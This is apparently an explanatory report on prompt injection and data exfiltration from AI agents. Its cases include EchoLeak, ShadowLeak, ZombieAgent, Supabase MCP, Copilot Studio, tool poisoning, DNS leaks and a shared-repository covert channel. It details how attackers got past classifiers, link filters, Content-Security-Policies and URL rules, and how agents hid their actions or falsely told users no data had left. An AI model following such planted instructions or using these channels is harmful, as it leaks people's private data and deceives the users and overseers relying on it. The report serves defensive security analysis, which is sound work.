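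Lockdown mode later turned out to have its own permissions bug. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) rates it as medium severity and lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected. When one server handled several users, it checked authors' permissions with the credentials of whichever user had signed in first. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that the server could therefore misjudge whether a text was safe to show to the other users.

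By July 2026, a similar attack had worked on a newer GitHub product, Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* reports that Noma Security posted a crafted issue in an organisation's public repository and got Agentic Workflows to leak data from the organisation's private repositories.

### One tool for the whole database

GitHub's server divides its work among many tools. The MCP server from Supabase, a company that provides databases to app developers, includes a tool that takes any query in SQL, the standard database language, as its argument and runs it. An agent can use this one tool to read support tickets, read secret keys and write a message, so removing other tools does not separate these actions.

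Row-level security in Supabase databases limits which rows of a table each user may read, so that a signed-in customer gets only their own tickets. Researchers at General Analysis showed in 2025 how an agent could give a customer more than those rules allow. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack.

The attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for a developer's coding agent to read a table of secret tokens and copy the contents into the ticket. Later, the developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets. The agent retrieves the planted instructions along with the tickets and follows them by querying the token table. The server connects to the database as service_role, a role exempt from the row-level rules, so the database returns the tokens. The agent then adds them to the ticket as a new message,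 and the attacker reads them there.

Row-level rules limited the attacker's legitimate access to her own ticket, but they did not restrict the agent. It could read every table, although the developer had asked only about tickets.

A Supabase engineer responded on the discussion site Hacker News. A few weeks earlier, the company had started recommending read-only access in its documentation and had begun wrapping query results in a warning that discourages the model from following instructions inside them. The engineer wrote that the published attacks no longer worked, even against weaker models, but that prompt injection in general remained unsolved. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or replied to its messages.

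Supabase's fuller response in September, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), says that there had been no reported leak of a customer's data through MCP. It denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it says remains fully enforced, but concedes that the server was running with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the database kept enforcing the rules for every role they covered, but they did not cover the agent's role.

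Supabase also admits that its warnings and experiments with filters reduced the risk without removing it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers, and to use test or anonymised data instead. E can then stay as large as before, because it contains nothing worth stealing. But Supabase acknowledges that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database and work directly on the live one.

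As Willison points out, read-only access would have stopped this attack because the agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket. But the agent could still have read them and leaked them through another tool that could send data out. In July 2026, Supabase still made both read-only access and the restriction to a single project optional. The connection addresses its dashboard generates include both settings, but a developer who leaves out the project setting gives the agent access to every project in the organisation.

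### Customer records by return of email

Zenity's attack on the Copilot Studio agent worked without any request from a developer or employee. After learning the names of the agent's file and tools, the researchers sent a third email asking for the file's contents. The agent mailed back the whole file, about ten rows. Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time, so an attacker could copy a list of the furniture shop's 40,000 customers with about 400 emails, which would be easy to automate.

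In the next email, the researchers told the agent to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool and email the records to them. The agent sent dozens of complete records, as many as would fit in one message, without anyone having to click on anything. This is a data-flow hijack by He and colleagues' definition, because the agent's normal job is also to fetch customer records and email them to someone.

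The records were not real, because Zenity had connected its copy of the agent to a Salesforce test environment, as Mitchell (2025) notes in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. The researchers did not attack McKinsey's own agent. The demonstration still shows that an agent of this design would have given its records to a stranger, at least until Microsoft intervened.

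Zenity reported the vulnerability to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the problem critical and paid Zenity $8,000. The original emails no longer work. Based on its own tests, Zenity believes the fix is mainly a filter that recognises injections, and warns that other wordings could get past it.

Tenable's results, published in December, suggest that such a filter could also miss requests like the one for reservations 23 to 25, which was a plain question with little in it for a filter to recognise. Tenable recommends that customers who build agents split up sensitive data and restrict which fields an agent can change.

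In August 2025, SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* reported that researchers had found over 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet. These agents are possible targets, but the count doesn't show how many of them hold private data or would follow an outsider's instructions.

### Configuration errors or vulnerabilities?

One common reaction to these cases is that the owners set their agents up badly. Johnson (2026) argues in *How Simple Prompt Injection Exposes Enterprise AI Agents* that the root problem is an identity with too many permissions, which prompt injection merely reveals. His company, CData, sells software that controls agents' access to business data. Zenity itself calls the agent in its demonstration "misconfigured", and heise attributes the GitHub leak partly to careless use.

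In the attacks on GitHub's server, Supabase and Copilot Studio, every API returned only what the credential allowed. By contrast, Datadog Security Labs found an ordinary software flaw in an MCP server for Postgres databases. The server was supposed to be read-only but let an agent execute arbitrary SQL statements, and a programmer can correct the code to enforce the read-only restriction. Lockdown mode's mix-up of users' credentials was also an ordinary software flaw.

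But calling a leak a configuration error implies that the owner could have configured the agent to do its job without exposing the data. With Tenable's travel agent, this would have been easy. A customer needs to see only his own booking, so the lookup could have checked who owned each reservation. A website page that showed any booking to anyone who typed its number would have an obvious bug. Johnson doubts that many companies would give a customer-facing agent this kind of data.

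Johnson considers an internal sales agent more realistic. It connects to Salesforce through one powerful account, and its instructions tell it to show each salesperson only their own territory. Johnson would instead run every query under the user's identity. Alice, an administrator, would then get all accounts, while Bob, a salesman, would get only those in his territory, even if he injected a prompt asking for the rest.

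That solves the problem of Bob, who is both the attacker and the owner of the token, but not the problem of an outsider whose text ends up in a customer's file. When Alice asks her agent about that customer, the agent reads the text while holding permission to see every account. Alice is supposed to have that permission, and the agent is correctly using her identity instead of a shared one, but E is still nearly the entire database.

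The GitHub user was in Alice's position. A token restricted to the public repository would have protected him, and if he never needed the agent to read his private code, giving it a broader token was a mistake. A developer who works on public and private projects together can't restrict the token so easily. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner complain that ordinary token permissions are often too rigid for agents.

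The Supabase developer could have used test data, but anyone answering real customers has to read real tickets. For Copilot Studio, Zenity mainly suggested letting only listed addresses trigger the agent. That would keep out strangers, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from customers, any of whom could be an attacker. Restricting the agent to the records of the company that wrote in would have protected other companies' records much better.

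Vendors have not agreed on a label either. Microsoft paid a bounty for what Zenity calls a misconfigured agent. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity said the makers of several other assistants had marked similar findings "won't fix", but Google and Salesforce told the magazine they had fixed theirs. Mitchell quotes Michael Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, as saying such hijacking "is not a vulnerability you can fix".

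The owner can often greatly reduce the size of the loss, as the configuration argument says, but that argument fails as a general explanation because some jobs require an agent to read both a stranger's text and records the stranger is not allowed to see. As long as the agent has permission to read both in the same session, E cannot be empty.

A commenter on Hacker News suggested taking permissions away during the session. Whenever the agent reads someone's text, the software would cut its permissions down to those that the writer also has. In the notation used here, G becomes G ∩ A, and

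(G ∩ A) \ A = ∅

so the hijack exposes nothing. The commenter expected this to be very hard to get right. The software would need to know who wrote each piece of text, including the customer's email that Nora pasted into an internal ticket. And the permissions shrink fast. If Mallory and Omar both have customer accounts, an agent that has read Mallory's ticket can open her record and answer her. If it then reads Omar's ticket in the same session, it can open only the records that both of them may see, and there are none. The shop would have to start a new session for every ticket, and Nora could no longer ask the agent to compare this week's complaints with the customers' order histories.

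## How the data leaves the system

When a hijacked agent reads Omar's record, the record enters the model's context window, on computers Mallory can't reach. It still has to get somewhere she can read it. In the attacks on GitHub's server, Supabase and Copilot Studio, the agent had a tool that could do this openly. Many assistants have no such tool, but researchers have extracted data from those as well.

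### Four kinds of channel

One of the oldest tricks uses an image. Suppose the shop's agent can't send email and only shows Nora its answers on a web page. Mallory's ticket gets the agent to end an answer with an image whose address points to Mallory's server and ends with Omar's street and postcode. When Nora's browser displays the answer, it requests the image using the full address. Web servers usually log every request, so Mallory finds Omar's details in her log, even if her server has no image to send back.

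Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram also load content automatically, fetching a preview of a link when it arrives in a message. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that people who talk to an agent through such an app can lose data without clicking anything. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a related leak from May 2026 in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without asking for approval. These emails could contain outside images whose addresses included a OneDrive link that let anyone download the user's files without signing in.

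Many assistants also open web pages from their provider's servers, and a page's address can carry data just as an image's can. The request never passes through the user's network, and nothing has to appear on the user's screen.

An agent can leak data without contacting an unfamiliar server by writing it into a record that the attacker already has permission to read. The pull request on GitHub and the message in the Supabase ticket were both such records.

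Finally, data can leave through traffic that the defender has approved or overlooked. Many developers restrict an agent's outgoing traffic, or egress, to an allow-list of destinations. A permitted destination may pass the data on to the attacker, or the agent may use a protocol that the list doesn't cover. This kind overlaps with the others, because some client or server still has to send the request, but here the data gets past a restriction that the defender has already set up.

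### EchoLeak: one email and four safeguards

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailbox, files and chat history, and only people inside the organisation can use it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could still steal data through it by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how they did it. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

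*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the attacker has no login and can't talk to Copilot, but can send an email to an employee. The email contains only text, so a spam filter has no malicious attachment to find. The employee occasionally uses Copilot for ordinary work, such as summarising recent emails, and Copilot can read whatever the employee can. One answer can leak only what is in the context window at that moment, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot has retrieved for the question.

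Copilot first had to retrieve the attacker's email. A short email about one topic matches few questions, so the researchers sent a very long one, which they expected the software to cut into passages. Each passage began with a heading on a common office subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and then repeated the instructions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he doesn't say how often.

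The first safeguard was a classifier, a model Microsoft used to catch injections before they reached Copilot. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioning an AI. Such an email looks much like a colleague's request to gather documents, which makes it hard for a classifier to catch.

Copilot couldn't send email, so the researchers had it put the data into a link. A second safeguard, a filter, removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Those answers are formatted in Markdown, which lets a writer put a link's address directly after its text, or put a label there and give the address on a separate line. The filter removed only the first kind of link. A user still had to click the link, but the filter also missed images written the second way, and images load without a click.

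The third safeguard, the Copilot page's Content-Security-Policy, then blocked the image. This policy lists the domains the browser may load things from, and the attacker's server wasn't on it. The researchers looked for a permitted domain that would forward the request. They found a SharePoint service that fetches outside content, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Microsoft Teams service didn't require this. The browser requested an "image" from Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams server then requested the attacker's URL, which contained the stolen data.

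The fourth safeguard was that Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email. The email included a request that its recipient never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not name it as a source.

The classifier and the document references depended on how a model interpreted the email, so careful wording was enough to defeat them. The link filter and the Content-Security-Policy were ordinary software with specific gaps that Microsoft could close. Ravia believes no setting available to customers could have prevented the EchoLeak attack.

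Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft made its first repairs in April 2025 and deployed the full fix on its servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and nobody has reported an attacker exploiting it. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity, which does not measure how likely an attack was, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

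The only known thefts using EchoLeak were the researchers' own demonstrations, and similar demonstrations go back to 2023, so Reddy and Gujral's description of it as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system is too strong. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls telling OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 about a zero-click leak through images. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat with a Content-Security-Policy, the same type of safeguard that EchoLeak later bypassed. Ravia argues more narrowly that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source, or could take only very limited data.

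Reddy and Gujral also compare eight defences against the steps of the attack. They rate four as able to stop the zero-click leak: a URL allow-list, a strict Content-Security-Policy, a controlled image proxy, and human approval. They rate separating outside text from trusted text as insufficient for that step. These ratings are reasoned guesses, because they didn't reproduce the attack or test the defences. A strict Content-Security-Policy helps only if none of the permitted domains will fetch a URL supplied by an attacker.

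A year later, in June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another way to leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through a permitted domain. The attack began when an employee clicked a link. The Next Web notes that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com domain, so phishing filters were unlikely to flag it. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the link contained instructions for Copilot, a timing bug affected how the page displayed the answer, and a Bing service got the request past the Content-Security-Policy. Bing's domain was already on the list Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft has since mitigated SearchLeak. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the two severity scores differed again, this time with Microsoft's lower, at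 6.5 against 7.5.

### ShadowLeak: a request from the provider's servers

Unlike EchoLeak, which needed the employee's browser to load something, the attack in Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) worked without the browser. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes searching the web and the user's connected accounts before writing a report.

In Radware's demonstration, a user who has connected a Gmail account to an agent asks it to research the day's emails. One email contains an employee's name and home address. Another, from the attacker, contains instructions that can be invisible to a human reader. The agent reads both, then opens a URL that points to the attacker's server and contains the employee's details.

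The researchers needed several tries to get this far. The agent refused a plain instruction to send the details out, even when they presented it as the user's own request. They then learned that the agent had a tool for opening web addresses directly. Naming that tool in the email sometimes worked, and blaming failures on the network so that the agent would retry worked more often. But the agent sometimes opened the address without including the personal details.

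The last change was to have the agent encode the details in Base64 first, supposedly to protect them. Base64 rewrites data using 64 common characters, but it doesn't protect the data because anyone can reverse it without a key. The attack then succeeded in all of Radware's repeated tests, although the company doesn't say how many it ran. Radware thinks the model was fairly easy to persuade, and that the encoding got the details past a lower layer of software that would have blocked readable personal data. The researchers couldn't inspect that layer, so they inferred this from the agent's behaviour and displayed reasoning.

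Renaming the data can have a similar effect to encoding it. Willison describes an attack by Zenity on the code editor Cursor in which a planted ticket asked the agent to find a "rotten apple", defined as a long string with a particular beginning, which is the format of a login token. Models often refuse to steal credentials, but in this attack the agent found the token and sent it out at least some of the time.

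Because OpenAI's servers made the request in ShadowLeak, security software on an employee's laptop or company network could not see it. Radware also found no limit on which addresses ChatGPT's agent could open. OpenAI already had such a limit for images in ChatGPT's answers, the channel that researchers knew best, through a check called url_safe that had existed since December 2023.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and on 3 September OpenAI marked it as resolved.

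In January 2026, Varonis disclosed a comparable attack on Microsoft's Copilot, called Reprompt. According to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, Reprompt leaked data through Copilot's own outgoing requests instead of an image. The attacker's server sent the instructions in stages, so a filter that checked only the opening prompt would have missed the later ones.

### One address per character

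After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, so it could no longer add a name or any other data to the end. The rule applies to the request whether or not the model detects an attack, so clever wording in an email shouldn't get around it.

Within weeks, Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed a way around the rule against agents building URLs. The attacker's email lists 37 complete URLs, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The agent finds the secret, converts it to lower case and opens the matching URLs in order. To send "omar", it opens the URLs for o, m, a and r. This doesn't break the rule because the agent only opens URLs it was given, and the attacker reads the secret from the order of the requests.

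If the attacker supplies M addresses and the agent opens one of them, the choice can carry at most

I = log₂ M bits

With 37 addresses, each request can carry log₂ 37, or about 5.2, bits. An attacker can send more per request by assigning an address to every pair of characters, which takes 37 × 37 = 1,369 addresses. The table shows how many requests are needed to leak a 200-character customer record.

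| Fixed addresses supplied | What one request signals | Bits per request | Requests for 200 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes or no | 1 | 1,200, at six per character |
| 37 | One character | 5.2 | 200 |
| 1,369 | Two characters | 10.4 | 100 |
| 50,653 | Three characters | 15.6 | 67 |

The attack in the last row is probably impractical, because the planted text would have to list every address in full. Before OpenAI's rule, a single request could have carried the whole record, so the rule made a theft of this size about two hundred times slower for an attacker using the 37-address version.

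Whether that is enough depends on what the attacker wants. At this rate, copying the furniture shop's 40,000 records would take eight million requests, far more than any support session would make. But a six-digit login code takes six requests, and a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a company plans to buy a competitor, takes one.

Requests can also arrive out of order, and if a browser or server has cached a page, a repeated letter may produce no second request. Radware dealt with the ordering problem by using 360 addresses, ten for each letter and digit, so that each address identifies both a character and its position in a block of ten. The attacker can then put the characters in order after they arrive.

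Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in one session. If the attacker had only 37 addresses, this would corrupt the message as soon as a letter repeated. Radware's numbered addresses wouldn't repeat within a block, so ten characters could still get out. The attacker would then need a new set of addresses to send more, which makes the rule a useful additional limit on longer texts.

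Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025 and sent a version three days later that it says worked every time. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates Radware's public report to 8 January 2026. (ZombieAgent could also save instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so that the leak continued in later conversations.)

### OpenAI's index and Anthropic's nested links

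OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless the link was in a public index or the user had supplied it in the chat, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records the URLs it finds on the public web. A URL that was already public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data, so the agent may load it automatically. For any other URL, either the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it.

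OpenAI considered a simple list of trusted websites but found two problems with it. Many reputable sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so checking the first domain doesn't show where the request ends up. A short list would also produce constant warnings, and users who see too many learn to click through them. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the new mechanism Safe Url and says it also covers Deep Research and the company's Atlas browser.

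The index makes ZombieAgent harder but doesn't rule it out. Rehberger points out that anyone with a reasonably large website probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for the alphabet and the ten digits. A planted text can assign a character to each page, and someone who can read the site's logs can decode the visits. He described using one address per letter in 2023, and he says OpenAI's technical paper on the new protection acknowledges the idea. He also worries that OpenAI's developers won't apply the check everywhere, since the macOS and iOS apps once lacked the earlier check. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address and doesn't claim that the pages an agent opens are free of injections.

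Anthropic had a similar rule with a different weakness. Its assistant Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited the last of these permissions. Paul set up a website with a fake login procedure that required Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. Each page led to another set of links, and the ones Claude chose spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

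Because each page supplied the next links, the letters arrived in order and no address had to repeat, so a ban on repeat visits would not have helped. OpenAI's index probably would have, since a crawler is unlikely to have recorded pages that the attacker's server generates for one conversation. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by preventing Claude's page-opening tool from following links in the pages it fetches. This is a significant loss for a research assistant, which often finds the most useful source by following a link from another one.

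### Writing the data into a shared calendar

Rules about web addresses don't stop attacks in which the agent never has to open one. In January 2026 the security company Miggo described such an attack on Google's assistant Gemini, which can read and create entries in a user's calendar.

The attacker put instructions in the description of a calendar invitation, and Gemini read them when the victim asked about the day's schedule. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains that Gemini then created a new event and wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into it. In many company set-ups, the other participants can see the new event's description (Çıtak, 2026, *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites*), so the attacker could read the summary there. Google had a separate model for detecting malicious prompts, but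 the instructions were in ordinary language and got past it. CyberInsider reports that Google confirmed the problem and added mitigations.

All of this traffic was between Google's assistant and Google's calendar. An allow-list would have had to permit it, because creating events is one of Gemini's functions. A useful check would verify that everyone who can read the event the agent is about to write may also read the meetings it summarizes. The result can change later if someone adds a participant or shares the calendar more widely.

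### When the approved destination passes data on

Allow-lists have also failed at their intended job of stopping requests to the attacker's server. Willison's notes include four cases from late 2025 and early 2026 in which the list worked as written but one of its entries was unsafe.

Noma Security's ForcedLeak (2025) was an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. The researchers used a public enquiry form to plant a lead, Salesforce's term for a potential customer. When an employee asked the agent about that lead, the agent gathered the email addresses of other leads and put them in an image URL. Salesforce's Content-Security-Policy allowed images only from trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data. Salesforce corrected the list and added a second check on the links its agents produce.

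The email application Superhuman allowed images from the Google domain that hosts both Google's documents and Google Forms. A form can save answers sent in a web address. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email made Superhuman's assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial and medical ones, to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the problem.

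The default allow-list for the browsing tool in Google's code editor Antigravity included a public service where anyone can create a page and see all the requests that reach it. PromptArmor used this service to get cloud credentials out of a developer's project. Programmers use the service to test their own software, which may be why it was on the list.

Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works on a user's files, can by default reach only certain domains. One of them hosts Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads from any customer with a valid key. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed that planted text containing an attacker's key could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The domain list allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers. Removing the domain from the list would be awkward because the product depends on Anthropic's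 services, and a domain list can't distinguish the user's account from the attacker's when both use the same domain.

### Leaking data through name lookups

A list of permitted websites can also fail to cover domain name lookups, which computers use to find websites. ChatGPT can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that OpenAI designed to have no internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that direct connections from the sandbox failed, as intended, but that it could still look up domain names.

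Before a computer connects to a website, it asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the site's numerical address. If no nearby server has the answer, the query goes to a server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run the server responsible for it. Code in the sandbox then puts a piece of the stolen data at the start of a name in the attacker's domain and looks up that name. The query carries the data to the attacker's server, even though the sandbox never connects to it. A full domain name can have up to 253 characters, so one lookup can carry far more data than one of ZombieAgent's requests.

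The attack required the victim to paste a malicious prompt into ChatGPT, perhaps one advertised as a way to unlock paid features, or to use a customised version of ChatGPT that the attacker had built. Check Point built one that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. According to Check Point, the model assumed the sandbox couldn't send anything out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's approval.

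The researchers used DNS replies to send commands into the sandbox. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

### What an allow-list has to cover

Willison argues that the outward channel is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. A developer can list the few places an agent needs to reach, unlike all the ways of wording an injection. But listing them by domain is too coarse, and Willison warns that choosing domains that can't leak data "turns out to be a tricky proposition".

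Each entry on a list of approved destinations should cover as little as possible. Microsoft's image policy in 2025 permitted every site under SharePoint's domain, where any customer has a site, including an attacker who signs up. Where many customers share one service, the software also has to check which account a request uses. The software has to follow redirects to their final destination, and the list can't include any service that stores or forwards what strangers send it. Somebody has to review the entries regularly, since a domain can change hands after the developer has approved it.

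The same restrictions have to apply to every part of the system that can send data out. For an assistant like ChatGPT, that means the user's browser, the mail and messaging programs that display the assistant's output, the provider's servers, and the code sandbox, including its DNS lookups. No single organisation controls all of these. A company that buys the assistant can manage its employees' browsers, but it depends on the provider to restrict requests from the provider's servers.

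Even a perfect list of permitted destinations would not stop the furniture shop's agent from leaking customer data. The agent has to email customers, so their addresses have to be on the list, and Mallory can become a customer by ordering a cushion. The list would then allow any email to her, whether it was about her cushion or contained Omar's home address. To block the email containing Omar's address, the software would have to detect that part of the text came from his record.

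## How injections cross between tools, tenants and build systems

The furniture shop built all three of its agent's tools and runs the agent only for its own staff. Other agents use tools from several suppliers, run code on infrastructure shared with strangers, or work inside the systems that build and publish software. Planted text can cross from one part of such a system to another, even when each part works as its developers intended.

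### Instructions in tool descriptions

When an application connects to an MCP server, the server sends it a list of tools, with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. The application puts the lists from every connected server into the same context window so the model can choose a tool and fill in its arguments. The model therefore reads text written by every server's operator, even when the user's request has nothing to do with that server.

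In *MCP Security Notification*, Invariant Labs (2025) gave the name "tool poisoning" to an attack in which the operator of a malicious server puts instructions to the model in a tool's description. PolicyLayer, a vendor of MCP security software, summarises Invariant's demonstration, in which a poisoned tool called "add" led an agent to hand over two files from the user's computer. One was a private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other machines as the user. The other was Cursor's MCP settings file, a type of file that often contains credentials for other servers.

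A server receives the arguments of every call to its tools, so an attacker who controls the server doesn't need a separate exfiltration channel. A malicious tool for adding two numbers can have an extra argument, and the agent can put the contents of a file there. An allow-list of destinations won't stop this, because the user connected the server on purpose.

Users are unlikely to notice a poisoned tool description. Luca Beurer-Kellner points out in a companion post that applications typically hide tool descriptions from users, although the descriptions influence which tools the model picks and how it reasons. Beurer-Kellner (2025) wants developers to examine descriptions as carefully as untrusted code. A description may also change after a user has read and approved it. Willison warns of a tool that looks safe on day one and is sending the user's keys to an attacker by day seven. MCP lets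 a server announce that its tools have changed, and PolicyLayer explains that a malicious server can use this announcement to replace harmless descriptions with poisoned ones.

Invariant called tool poisoning a critical vulnerability in MCP and listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor among those susceptible to it, although the protocol delivers tool descriptions exactly as it should and the model has to read them. A well-trained model should ignore commands in Mallory's ticket, but a tool description is supposed to tell it what to do. "Look up the order number before calling this tool" is a legitimate description, even though it gives an instruction about a different tool. Even a model that never confused roles would have to judge which of a supplier's instructions went beyond the supplier's own tool.

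### Steering calls to someone else's tool

A poisoned tool description can cause a leak even if the agent never calls that tool. Suppose the shop adds an MCP server from a small courier firm for looking up delivery prices. The price tool's description includes a made-up rule that every email about an order must also go to an address at the courier. Nora asks the agent to write to Omar about his sofa. The agent calls the shop's genuine email tool and adds the courier as a second recipient. The email server receives a valid request from an authorised agent. The courier's server receives no call, so its records show nothing odd.

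This is tool shadowing, which PolicyLayer defines as a malicious tool whose description changes what an unrelated, trusted tool should do. In He and colleagues' terms, it is a data-flow hijack. Removing the price tool would help, but the shop would first have to suspect it, and the suspicious email came from a different supplier's tool.

The exposure set from the furniture shop's records also covers this case. If Gᵢ is what the agent may read through server i, an agent with n servers may read

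G = G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ

and the operator of any one server can try to reach all of it. The courier's price list adds almost nothing to G. It does add a writer who has no right to see most of G. With n servers there are n(n − 1) ways for one server's text to affect calls to another, which makes 6 for three servers, 20 for five and 90 for ten. Most of these will never matter, but nobody who approves servers one at a time looks at any of them.

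The servers don't have to be malicious either. An honest server can return Mallory's product review, which can lead the agent to read customer records on a second server and email them out through a third. Users who mix servers can assemble the lethal trifecta from parts that are each safe alone.

SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* reports one measurement, from a January 2026 paper on automated "implicit" tool poisoning, in which attacks succeeded in up to 84.2% of attempts across 12 agents. This is the highest success rate, and the average could be far lower. It is still good evidence that at least one agent was highly vulnerable to a poisoned description. The measurement assumes that the user has already connected the malicious server, so it doesn't show how many users would do so, just as tests that put planted text straight into the context window don't show whether an agent would retrieve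 it.

### One package repository for many accounts

A tenant is one customer of a service that many customers share. ChatGPT runs code in sandboxes called containers, and one account's containers can't connect directly to another's. Check Point Research, which had earlier found the DNS channel out of the sandbox, published a way around this barrier on 8 September 2026 in Alexey Bukhteyev's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*. CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) dates the discovery to June.

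Code often needs third-party libraries, which a container without internet access can't download from the usual public sites. OpenAI therefore gave all the containers access to an internal package repository that ran JFrog's Artifactory.

Artifactory stores packages and lets users attach properties to them. A property is a named value that an engineering team might use to record that someone has checked a file. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the credentials inside each container were enough to change some of these properties as well as fetch packages. The researchers wrote a test value to a property of a stored file from one account, then read it from a second account.

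This made the repository a covert channel, a path for messages that its designers never meant to carry any. The properties held ordinary text, or other data that the researchers had encoded as text in Base64. Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, adds that a sender could cut a long message into pieces and the recipient could put it back together. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so n bytes need

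⌈4⌈n/3⌉ / p⌉ properties

if each property holds p characters. With room for 1,000 characters, say, four properties would hold an email of 3,000 bytes. ZombieAgent, at one character per request, would need about 3,000 requests for an email of that length.

To read a victim's Gmail through the channel, the attacker also had to get an instruction into the victim's session. A container could read only what another container had written, and the victim's container would not write out the victim's mail without such an instruction. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to plant the instruction. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT) with the instruction in its configuration.

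After that, one ordinary message from the victim triggered the attack. In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question. In the same turn, it read the attacker's command from the properties in the repository, fetched email data through the victim's Gmail connection and wrote the result back to the repository, where the attacker's own ChatGPT session collected it. ChatGPT mentioned none of this in its answer. Divya reports that a label saying ChatGPT had "Talked to Gmail" appeared only after the email data had been taken.

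Because the channel worked in both directions, the attacker could keep the command in the repository and use the shared conversation only to send ChatGPT there for instructions. A filter that checked the conversation would have found no mention of email, and the attacker could replace the command later without changing the text the victim had opened.

The bug described in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* exposed mail only if the victim had already connected Gmail and opened or pasted something from the attacker. As IlSoftware.it stresses, an attacker could not pick an account and read its mail, so the headline suggests a broader attack than the researchers showed. Because it needed action from the victim, the attack was more demanding than the zero-click EchoLeak. An attacker could potentially also reach other connected services, such as Google Drive,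 Microsoft Teams and GitHub, as well as uploaded files and the conversation itself.

OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had taken the Artifactory instance out of service, and the channel was closed by the time the researchers finished their report. The researchers carried out the Gmail theft themselves as a demonstration.

Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider", which needs only to be persuaded "through text it was never meant to trust". That description fits the shared conversation fairly well but not the custom GPT, whose builder is supposed to give the model instructions through its configuration. A model that obeys those instructions has not confused anyone's role. The mistake, if there is one, is running a stranger's instructions in the same session as the user's Gmail connection.

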